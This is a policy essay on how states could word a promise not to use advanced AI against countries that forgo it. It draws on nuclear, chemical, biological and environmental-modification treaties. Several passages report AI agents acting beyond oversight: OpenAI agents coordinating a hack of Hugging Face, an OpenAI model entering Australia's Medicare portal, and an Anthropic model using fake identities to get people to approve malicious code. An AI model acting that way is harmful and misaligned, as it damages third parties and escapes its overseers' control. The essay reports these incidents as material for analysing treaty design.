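# Defining what counts as using advanced AI against another state

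## What a non-use assurance is and why AI makes its scope hard to define

A non-use assurance is a promise by one state not to use a particular means against another. Diplomats usually call it a negative security assurance, and nearly all such assurances concern nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes the nuclear kind as a guarantee by five powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have formally given them up. Most of the world's states have done so under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

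States could make a similar bargain over artificial intelligence. One state, the recipient, would agree not to develop advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at the time (also called frontier AI). Another state, the assurer, would keep developing it and promise never to use it against the recipient.

A recipient would have good reason to ask for this. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write that a country that alone held very powerful AI might use it to design "wonder weapons", mount devastating cyberattacks, or interfere in foreign politics with unusually well-made influence operations. They call these capabilities speculative, but a government could fear them without being sure of them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that a lead in AI can grow, because good AI speeds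 up the development of better AI, until those behind cannot practically catch up. A country that renounced nuclear weapons can still change its mind and start building them, since the technology dates from the 1940s. After sitting out several years of AI development, a country may have no way back, so it would depend much more on the promise.

### Promises not to attack and promises to help

The nuclear bargain took shape while states were still negotiating the NPT. Non-aligned countries wanted the treaty itself to contain a firm guarantee against nuclear use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *1995 Review and Extension Conference*. *United States Policy on Negative Security Assurances* recounts that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union indicated they would offer assurances if the talks succeeded, so the countries insisting on this guarantee dropped their demand.

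The non-nuclear states first received a positive security assurance, which is a promise to help. In Resolution 255 of June 1968, the UN Security Council welcomed the intention of certain states to assist any non-nuclear party to the treaty that suffered a nuclear attack or was threatened with one. Reaching Critical Will's *Negative security assurances* notes that the non-nuclear members then began pressing for legally binding negative assurances, which they felt protected them better. Their preference was reasonable, because help would arrive after the attack and would depend on a council where every likely attacker holds a veto. A negative assurance requires only that the state giving it not attack.

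Efforts to secure binding negative assurances have had partial success. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone, brought the first one. A general treaty for all non-nuclear states is still a proposal, although Pakistan has put a resolution on the subject to the UN General Assembly every year since 1990, according to NTI's *Proposed Internationally Legally Binding Negative Security Assurances*.

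Most of the rewards that researchers have suggested for states that accept limits on AI are promises to help. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found three main inducements: joint research, a share in AI resources and technology, and favourable terms of trade. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the sharing further into resources, access and profits. Any of these could be worth a great deal to a poorer country, but none of them stops the giver from attacking it. The giver could provide cheap access to last year's model while using a newer one to search the recipient's power grid for weaknesses.

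### No state has yet made the offer

As of early December 2026, no state is known to have offered another a non-use assurance in return for forgoing frontier AI. The closest thing is a limited understanding between the two leading AI powers. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This understanding covers how each country makes its decisions, but leaves both free to use AI against the other as long as a person is involved.

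Earlier steps promised less. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which drew on both official texts. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. More widely, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found that many talks on AI and security in 2025 were still trying to agree on terminology and identify the main concerns.

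American policy towards China currently takes the opposite approach. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks. A rival that falls behind because it lacks chips has not agreed to renounce anything, so no one owes it a non-use assurance in return.

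Some written proposals come closer to a non-use assurance. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could commit itself not to threaten other countries' survival, and Aarne and Petrie discuss "sovereignty guarantees" from a leading AI state. In both schemes, the weaker side does not have to give up AI, and the main thing it gives in return is not striking first out of fear. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which every party forgoes the most dangerous systems, so none needs to promise restraint in using them.

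### Why the nuclear wording needs so little explanation

In 1995 all five nuclear powers restated their assurances, and the NPT Briefing Book's *Security Assurances* (2026) reprints the texts. China pledged "not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon States" at any time and under any circumstances. The other four declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against such states, except in response to an attack that one of them carried out alongside a nuclear-armed ally. None of the five powers defined "nuclear weapon" or "use".

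One unclear point in nuclear assurances is whether they cover threats. Of the negative assurances given in 1995, only China's does. The United States used the wider phrase "use or threaten to use" in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as the Arms Control Association notes. Whether a threat counts matters to an assurance's scope because the main purpose of a nuclear arsenal is to deter without being fired. But the question is small, and adding the words "or threaten to use" settles most of it.

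The wording can be this short because a nuclear warhead is a distinct object that nobody keeps for another reason, and its use is a single event, at a particular place and time, that the whole world notices. Nuclear detonations also have almost no civilian purpose. Both superpowers once experimented with them for digging and mining, which is why the renunciation in the NPT covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants do have peaceful uses, and diplomats have argued about them for decades, but a non-use assurance applies only when somebody sets off a bomb.

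A non-use promise is harder to define when it covers more than the final act of using a weapon. The Budapest Memorandum of 1994, under which Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state, contained the usual nuclear pledge from Russia, Britain and the United States. The three governments also undertook to refrain from economic coercion meant to subordinate Ukraine's sovereign rights to their own interests. A nuclear detonation is easy to identify, but lawyers could dispute whether a rise in the price of gas is coercion or ordinary commerce. Clear wording doesn't guarantee compliance either. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of 2022 violated the memorandum's clearest clauses, on borders and the use of force.

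### What changes when the means is AI

An AI model is a very large file of numbers that computers run. Engineers can copy it in hours and alter it the next day, and the same model can serve a bank, a school and an army. Patell and Guest mention that the US defence department has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell AI to the public. An inspector may therefore have no separate military stockpile to count.

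Using AI also has no moment that corresponds to detonation. A model inside a government answers requests all day, and most of the answers stay inside it. The victim of a cyberattack may discover the intrusion months later and still not know whether a person or a model wrote the code. Technology that AI helped to discover could also be used against a rival when no AI is running, which Patell and Guest call the problem of dual-use AI inventions. If a model helps to design a missile in 2027 and an army fires it in 2035, it is unclear whether the army has used AI against anyone and, if so, in which year.

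The scope of a non-use assurance is hard to define mainly because AI assists ordinary government work. Suppose a foreign ministry uses a model to translate newspapers from a neighbouring country. The translations help consular staff warn travellers about floods, and they also help an intelligence officer work out which provincial politicians resent the capital. The software is the same in both cases, and quite possibly so is the request. Translation of this kind is dual-use, which means that it serves both peaceful and hostile purposes. The model is also general-purpose, so it can just as readily draft a budget or plan a delivery route. Negotiators can't write down all of its uses, as they could for an industrial chemical with one peaceful use and one hostile use.

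Inspecting the machine more closely would not help much. Aarne and Petrie, who study chips that could enforce rules on the computations they run, concede that it would be hard for a chip to detect whether it is flying a drone at all, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. They observe that misuse often lies in what people do with the result of a computation. If that is right, a promise about AI has to describe conduct and cannot simply name a thing, as a nuclear pledge does.

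A non-use assurance is useful only if it adds to what the law already requires. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so a state that gave up frontier AI in return for a promise that it would not be attacked by any means would gain little. China's nuclear pledge adds to the Charter by ruling out one weapon "under any circumstances", including in a war that China is fighting lawfully. An AI pledge could do the same for AI, or it could cover hostile acts that fall short of force. Either way, its drafters would have to specify which acts it covers.

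### The three blanks

A sentence such as "we will never use advanced AI against you" leaves open which systems it covers, what counts as using them, and what makes a use "against" a state.

Most proposals for AI treaties define which systems they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation.

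As for use, six kinds of act are the main candidates:

- A cyberattack, in which AI finds weaknesses in the recipient's computer systems or carries out the break-in itself.
- Military force, whether through autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, or through decision-support systems, which analyse and recommend while a person formally decides.
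- An influence operation, an organised and often hidden attempt to shape opinion or politics in the recipient's country.
- Economic coercion, for instance when AI identifies the imports that the recipient can least do without and the assurer threatens to cut them off.
- Intelligence collection, in which AI sifts intercepted messages, satellite images and public records for what the recipient would rather keep to itself.
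- Strategic planning, in which AI works out how the assurer should bargain with the recipient, contain it or fight it, and touches nothing outside the assurer's own offices.

The word "against" is clear in a nuclear pledge, where the target is more or less the place the bomb lands. With AI, it could mean many things. Patell and Guest limit it to acts that threaten a country's survival, but a promise with that limit would permit most of what is listed above. At the other extreme, "against" could mean anything that leaves the recipient worse off. No government would sign a promise that broad, because it would be broken if the assurer's companies used AI to design a better car and so closed a factory in the recipient's country.

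## What "advanced AI", "use" and "against" could mean

"Advanced AI" looks like the easiest of the three terms to define, because engineers can measure a model. Drafters could set a threshold for training computation or for capability, list systems by name, or cover any system more capable than anything the recipient has. All four definitions become less suitable over time, though in different ways.

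### Four definitions of "advanced AI"

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require supervision of those between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous. By the paper's estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took slightly more than 10^24 operations each.

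A computation threshold is attractive because a developer knows roughly how many chips it ran and for how long. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today will take under 10^24 in a little over three years, and a promise with the old threshold will no longer cover it. The draft treaty lets its parties change the thresholds later, and they all have the same reason to lower them because they have all accepted the same halt. Under a non-use assurance, only the state receiving the promise wants a lower threshold, and the state making it would have to agree to the change.

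A limit on training also ignores how many copies of a model someone runs. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). A state could do a lot of damage with ten thousand copies of a model that falls below the limit.

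A capability threshold classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. The United States has one in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Several departments write a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The test stays relevant when training gets cheaper, but rare abilities become ordinary. In April 2026 Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. A promise set at that level would have covered very few systems that spring. Once everyday coding assistants reach that level, the same promise will cover the assurer's office software, and the assurer will want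 to renegotiate.

A state receiving an assurance would also care who tests the systems. A memo published by the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both helps set the benchmark and makes the final decision, with no outside check. The memo is concerned with credibility at home, but the problem would be much worse in an assurance to another state, because the assurer's own spy agency would use a secret test to decide which of its government's systems the promise covered.

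A list of named systems is the easiest definition of "advanced AI" to read, but it also goes out of date the fastest. A list written in late 2025 could have included DeepSeek-R1 but not Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the following April. A developer can also retrain a listed model slightly and sell it under a new name. Someone could keep adding to the list, but the promise would then depend on how diligently they did so.

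The relative test would cover any system more capable than the recipient's best. It needs no numerical threshold, adjusts as technology advances, and addresses the capability gap that the recipient fears. But the assurer can weaken the promise by sharing its models. Suppose it rewards the recipient with access to last year's model, as several of the benefit-sharing proposals recommend. That model now counts as the recipient's best, so the assurer may use any system up to that level against it.

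Open models have the same effect without either side doing anything. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate its breach. If "has" includes whatever the recipient could download, every such release narrows the assurance. Drafters could fix the comparison at what the recipient had on the day it signed, but that would amount to a capability threshold set on that date.

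An assurance probably doesn't need a precise definition of advanced AI. A ban on developing AI does, because it stops useful research on any system the definition covers. A promise of non-use stops only hostile acts, so the assurer loses little if it covers too many systems, provided that the list of forbidden acts is short. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, a section of American federal law, defines AI as machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals that humans set. A promise never to let any such system break into the recipient's power grid would be workable, but a promise never to let one contribute to anything hostile would cover even the route planner in an army lorry. Drafters who define AI loosely therefore have to define "use" and "against" more exactly.

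### Two names for one technology

They would still have to agree on what to call the technology, and the United States and China have already failed to do that in a much less demanding text. In September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both passages, which are otherwise almost identical. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, though the Chinese announcement didn't use it.

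President Trump introduced the term "super intelligence" because he dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", so in his usage the two mean the same thing. Researchers use the word much more narrowly. The draft treaty on superintelligence defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence again in Shenzhen in November but did not define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

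For now this hardly matters. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangement does not restrain either country's AI development and has no means of enforcement or verification. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. One purpose of the dialogue is to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and officials can do that without agreeing on what to call the technology.

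The same mismatch could decide a dispute over a non-use assurance. Suppose the assurer's text promises never to use "super intelligence" against the recipient, while the recipient's text says "AI". The assurer then breaks into the recipient's finance ministry with a competent but unremarkable model. The recipient would call this a breach, the assurer would reply that nothing superintelligent was involved, and both would be reading their own texts correctly.

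### How much involvement counts as use

Military organisations already use AI at very different distances from the violence. Lonergan mentions autonomous manoeuvre and target acquisition, targeting recommendations, intelligence analysis and routine back-office work. Extended a little at the bottom, the range makes a ladder:

1. AI acts alone. It picks the target and attacks, and nobody is watching.
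2. AI acts under supervision, and a person can stop it.
3. AI recommends an action, and a person accepts or rejects it.
4. AI analyses. It sorts and summarises material from which people draw their own conclusions. Most strategic planning, the faintest use among the six candidate acts, belongs here or one rung higher.
5. AI helped to design the weapon years earlier, and no AI runs when somebody fires it.
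6. AI made the assurer's economy richer, and the extra tax revenue paid for the weapon.

Nearly everyone would count the top rung of the ladder as use, and hardly anyone would count the bottom one. Drafters could use one of three tests to draw the line between them. A but-for test counts an act as use if it would not have happened without AI. An added-harm test counts it if AI made the act materially more harmful. A decision test counts only acts that AI itself decided on.

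A missile that an AI model helps design in 2027 and an army fires in 2035 is a good test of "advanced AI", "use" and "against". Suppose officers choose the target, a radar station on the edge of a town in the recipient's country, and no AI runs on the day of the strike.

Under the but-for test, whether AI was used depends on what the army would have done without it. If it would have fired an older missile at the same station, the attack would have happened anyway, so AI was not used. If the older missiles could not have reached the station, AI was used. The evidence is in war plans that the recipient will never see.

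The but-for test also gives strange results at both ends of the ladder. A machine that chooses a target and fires by itself falls outside the promise if a human crew would have fired too, which is absurd for a promise about AI. At the other end, a country that could afford a war only because AI had enlarged its economy counts as using AI when it fights that war. The test also gets harder to apply every year, because after a decade of AI-assisted engineering nobody can describe the army that would have existed without AI.

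To apply the added-harm test, suppose half of the old missiles land within 300 metres of the target, half of the new ones land within 50, and a missile destroys the station if it lands within 100. If the shots scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance that a missile destroys the station is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)^2), where R is 100 metres and C is the distance within which half the shots land. An old missile destroys the station about 7% of the time and a new one about 94%, so AI made the attack far more harmful to the station.

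But an army with old missiles could get the same 94% by firing 36 of them. About 18 would land more than 300 metres away, some of them in the town. For the people living there, AI made the attack much less harmful, and the assurer would certainly bring this up. So an added-harm test has to specify whose harm counts, what alternative attack to compare with, and how much extra harm is "material". One clear merit of the test is that it counts analysis and recommendations only when they made a difference.

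Under the decision test, AI was not used, because people fired the missile. This test doesn't require guessing what would have happened otherwise, and it resembles the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions. It is also the least useful test to a recipient, because it allows everything from the third rung down. An officer who approves a machine's targets at one a minute has formally decided on each of them. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged the US and Chinese governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

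The same missile therefore passes one test and arguably fails another, and its result under the third depends on secret documents. A simpler rule might work better than any of these tests. It would count AI as used if it runs while the assurer prepares or carries out a particular act against the recipient. This rule covers the top four rungs. Computer logs can record whether the AI was running, and nobody has to imagine a world without AI to apply the rule.

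The rule does not cover the missile. This is a real drawback, because the "wonder weapons" that Patell and Guest describe are among the things a recipient has most reason to fear, and nobody can write a treaty limit on a weapon that does not exist yet. Still, a recipient would probably do better to seek limits on new weapons as they appear than to try to prove in 2035 which software an engineer used in 2027.

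### Aim and effect

An act can be "against" a country because someone aimed it there or because it harmed the country. Often both are true, but an attack can fail, and a self-spreading program meant for one country's army can shut down another country's hospitals. A promise that defines "against" by the intended target covers the failed attack but not the harm to the hospitals, and a promise that defines it by effect does the reverse.

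Patell and Guest avoid much of this difficulty by counting only threats to a country's survival, which a government could hardly pose by accident or without anyone noticing. The drafters still have to choose how to treat the smaller acts that a recipient would also want to rule out.

It is hard to infer a user's aim from what an AI system did. Before it turned to GLM 5.2, Hugging Face had tried leading American models for the same forensic work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the models' providers could not distinguish launching an attack from responding to one, so their safeguards blocked the attack code the company needed analysed. If the firm that runs a model can't tell whether a request serves attack or defence, an inspector who reads the log two years later will struggle too.

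Intentions also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Officials are replaced, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. A government might build a system to find weaknesses in its own power grid, and its successor might use it against a neighbour's. If the promise depends on intention, it has to be the intention at the time of the act, since everyone may have meant well when the system was built.

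### When nobody gave the order

In 2026 AI systems began to have effects that, as far as anyone has shown, were unintended. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI described this as part of an internal training and evaluation exercise and reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

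In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* lists this case among recent instances of AI acting without human oversight. Anyone the model contacted would have had good reason to suspect a deliberate attack.

Suppose the United States had given Australia a non-use assurance before June. It would have kept its word under an intent test, because nobody told the model to enter the portal and, in OpenAI's account, the US government played no part. There is a good argument for using this test. A promise concerns what a government chooses to do, and if every malfunction broke it, an assurance would fail the first time a company's agent entered the wrong server by accident. Treating accidents as breaches could be dangerous too. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings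 Institution, whose proposals AsiaOne reported alongside Jiang's, warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The victim might struggle to tell any of these from an attack ordered by its rival.

That same confusion would make an intent test convenient for a cheat. The assurer and its companies hold all the instructions, training records and logs that would prove intent, and a recipient that has given up frontier AI may not have the tools to analyse them even if it gets them. An assurer that wanted to look around a foreign health ministry's systems could give an agent a vague task and an open network connection, then express regret afterwards. Nobody would even have to lie, because a company that keeps running agents with live internet access after several have misbehaved could have predicted the next intrusion without ordering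 it.

The reply is strong enough that a recipient should not accept a test based only on intent, but that doesn't mean every accident should count as a breach. The assurance could require the assurer to report an intrusion, stop it, hand over the logs and repair the damage, whether or not anyone intended it. The assurer would break its promise if it failed to do these things, or if similar accidents kept happening. Denying intent would then gain the assurer much less, because these duties would still apply.

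The US-China incident channel is an early and much weaker version of this. Bessent has described it as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. Jiang's proposed military hotline would similarly let one side tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* when the governments announced it. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

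Speed may be the bigger problem. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the existing military hotline has a poor record. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. Sisson, Jiang and their colleagues expect that an AI incident could leave a government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. A duty to report would still be useful at that pace, but mostly for judging afterwards whether the assurer kept its promise.

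### Companies, proxies and allies

The model in the Australian portal belonged to a company, as most frontier AI does. An assurance that binds only "the government" might therefore not cover most of the systems that could reach a recipient.

Patell and Guest still focus on the US government, because they expect the most serious acts to come from bodies such as the military, which can buy what it needs from private firms. They also say foreign governments may see close links between the US government and American AI companies even where the links are limited. Their example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Similarly, a recipient is likely to regard an intrusion by an American company's agent as an American intrusion.

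International law is more demanding. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private group's act counts as the state's if the group was following the state's instructions or was under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice had already applied a strict test in 1986, when it found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua but did not hold the United States responsible for everything the rebels did.

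By that standard, the promise covers a contractor that hacks a recipient's ministry on the defence department's orders, because the contractor is acting for the assurer, but not a company that steals a competitor's designs for its own profit. The cases between these two are harder. An assurer might give a friendly hacking group free access to its best model without ever mentioning a target, or it might know that a criminal gang is renting a model from one of its companies and do nothing. Both would leave the recipient worse off, yet under the ordinary law of state responsibility the assurer could plausibly deny that the intrusions were its own acts.

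To fill the gap, a recipient could ask for a second promise that the assurer will take reasonable steps to stop its companies and residents from doing what the assurer itself may not do. The assurer could promise only effort, not results, because companies sell these systems to the general public and no government can guarantee how every customer will behave. Even making that effort would require powers over the companies. American developers take part in the testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 voluntarily, so the US government would probably need firmer law before it could make and keep such a promise.

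Allies on either side create a gap in the assurance. The assurer could lend its best model to an ally that has promised nothing, and let the ally attack. In a joint campaign, it would be hard to separate the assurer's use of AI from its ally's. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has pointed to AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. If only the US or only Israel had owed Iran an assurance, then to prove a breach Iran would have had to show whose AI chose which target. A ban on lending AI for acts that the assurer itself may not commit would close part of this gap, but only if the assurer could control what its ally does with the model.

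The recipient's allies and property abroad raise the opposite difficulty. A break-in at a foreign branch of a recipient's bank, or an attack on a neighbour that the recipient has sworn to defend, might or might not count as "against" the recipient. Drafters could confine the promise to the recipient's territory and to its government's systems anywhere in the world. That would exclude the bank branch and the neighbour, but both sides would know this in advance. The assurer would probably also want an exception for when the recipient joins an attack by another AI power, much like the exception that four of the nuclear powers kept in their 1995 assurances.

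## How earlier treaties defined forbidden uses of dual-use technology

Governments have often wanted to forbid a hostile use of something that they also wanted to keep. Factories need chemicals that can kill people, vaccine makers need dangerous germs, and in the 1970s many farmers hoped that scientists would learn to make rain. Treaties can separate the forbidden uses from the permitted ones in five main ways:

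- A line by object singles out a thing, such as a nuclear warhead, whatever its owner wants it for.
- A line by purpose depends on what the owner wants the thing for. The same chemical can be a weapon in an army's hands and a disinfectant at a waterworks.
- A line by effect forbids harm of a certain kind or size.
- A line by target protects certain places or people. The first protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, protects dams and dykes in this way, with exceptions, and UN members have endorsed a norm against damaging critical infrastructure through cyber operations.
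- A line by manner governs how a state acts, for instance by requiring that people control the weapons it uses.

Most treaties define forbidden uses by some mix of purpose, effect and object. The chemical and biological weapons conventions rely mainly on purpose, and the Environmental Modification Convention adds a test of effect. Negotiators trying to ban weapons in space have started from the object itself.

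### Purpose: toxic chemicals and germs

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical, along with the ingredients for making it, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, no matter where or how it was made.

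Lawyers call this technique the general purpose criterion. It bans a thing for every purpose except those on a list, and the convention's list has four entries:

1. Industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes.
2. Protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons.
3. Military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel.
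4. Law enforcement, including the control of riots at home.

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals by default, and anyone who holds one has to fit one of four exceptions. It does not define a "chemical weapons purpose", as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out. Because the test is purpose, police may fire tear gas at rioters, but an army that uses the same canister as a method of warfare is using a chemical weapon.

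Because of this default, the formula also covers substances that nobody has invented yet. Under the general purpose criterion, a new poison is a chemical weapon from the day somebody makes it without a permitted purpose. A treaty that listed forbidden poisons would cover only those its drafters knew of, and a chemist could evade it by altering a molecule. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were on none of the convention's lists in 2018, when somebody used one in England to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. They were still chemical weapons under the convention, and the parties added them to the lists afterwards.

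Those lists, called schedules, tell governments what to declare and inspectors what to check. An annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 comes close to defining weapons by the substance itself, because its chemicals have hardly any peaceful use. Lists are useful for inspection, but an accused state can defend itself by pointing out that a chemical is not listed. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench, notes that Russia tends to stress the schedules over the general criterion, including in arguments about chlorine, which is on none of them.

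The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has an older, shorter version of the same formula. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), quotes the parties' undertaking never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and amounts "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means disease-preventing, as with vaccines.) For equipment, the test is instead whether somebody designed it to deliver such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

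Pearson (2001), in *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference*, writes that this wording covers all biological agents, past, present and future. The parties have still kept restating this. At their 1980 review conference, they called the article comprehensive enough to cover recent science. They mentioned genetic engineering by name in 1986 and added the study of genomes in 1996. By 2006 they had declared that the article applied to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields, in a text reprinted in the BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011). These statements did not change the treaty, but in Pearson's view they strengthened it by stopping anyone from claiming that a new technique fell outside it.

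An AI assurance would need similar updating, but much more often. Parties to the biological convention meet to review it about every five years. On that schedule, parties to an AI assurance who met at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, would not have met again until about the end of 2026.

Unlike a non-use assurance, the chemical and biological conventions forbid possession. The main article of the biological convention doesn't mention use, which a 1925 treaty had already banned, but the convention's parties later reaffirmed that any hostile use is "effectively a violation" of that article. A ban on possession lets inspectors apply the purpose test to physical evidence, by comparing what a laboratory holds with its declared work. Cancer research could plausibly explain a gram of ricin, for example, but not a tonne. The OPCW calls this the principle of consistency.

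A tonne of ricin suggests a weapons purpose because it is far more than peaceful work needs, but the number of copies of an AI model is not a good sign of how they will be used. One copy may be enough for an attack, and a large hospital might run more copies than a small army does.

Chlorine is a closer comparison. According to The Trench, the world produces more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, too much for any inspection scheme to work. In practice, the ban operates when someone releases the gas as a weapon, and investigators then have to establish what happened. A ban on AI uses defined by purpose would work the same way, but investigators would have worse evidence. A chlorine attack leaves cylinders, contaminated soil and casualties, yet international investigators took until January 2023 to report reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the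 town of Douma in April 2018. If a state used a model to read stolen letters, the victim might never find out.

### Effect: the environmental modification convention

During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to make rain over Laos by seeding clouds. The results were negligible, but the idea alarmed the US Senate, which called for a treaty. This led to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use of Environmental Modification Techniques* (1977), or ENMOD.

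ENMOD is probably the closest precedent for an AI assurance, because it forbids the hostile use of a technique while protecting its peaceful use. Article III says the convention shall not hinder peaceful modification of the environment, and the parties undertake to exchange scientific information about it. They don't have to give up any equipment. What they renounce is "military or any other hostile use", and a breach requires all of the following:

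1. The state responsible is a party to the convention.
2. It uses an environmental modification technique, meaning that it changes the Earth or outer space through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes".
3. Its use is military or otherwise hostile.
4. The effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe.
5. The technique is the means of destroying, damaging or injuring another party.

Each condition narrows what the convention forbids. The American delegate explained to the other negotiators that the word "deliberate" excludes side effects, such as the craters that bombs leave. The fifth condition excludes harm to countries that have not joined. Most delegations wanted this because countries that were protected without joining would have had no incentive to join. Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant?*, a long legal study of the convention, adds that damage must actually occur. If an AI assurance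 had the same wording, an assurer that tried and failed to black out the recipient's capital would not have broken its promise.

The negotiators agreed on what the three words in the fourth condition mean:

- "Widespread" means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources, or other assets.

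The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention covers techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, so an effect has to meet only one of these criteria. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses almost the same words but forbids far less, because damage must be "widespread, long-term and severe". Its drafters also took "long-term" to mean a decade or more, and they thought the devastation of French battlefields in the First World War would not qualify.

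The convention's text defines an environmental modification technique but not these three words. The negotiating committee recorded their meanings as "understandings" and sent them to the UN General Assembly with the draft. Some scholars therefore treat the understandings only as preparatory work, which interpreters consult when a text is unclear. Jarose thinks they carry more weight because governments have relied on them ever since. Italy's delegate said in 1984 that they had virtually become part of the convention. A side document to an AI assurance would be easier to update than the assurance itself, but a recipient should want at least the basic definitions in the main text, where nobody can dismiss them as background.

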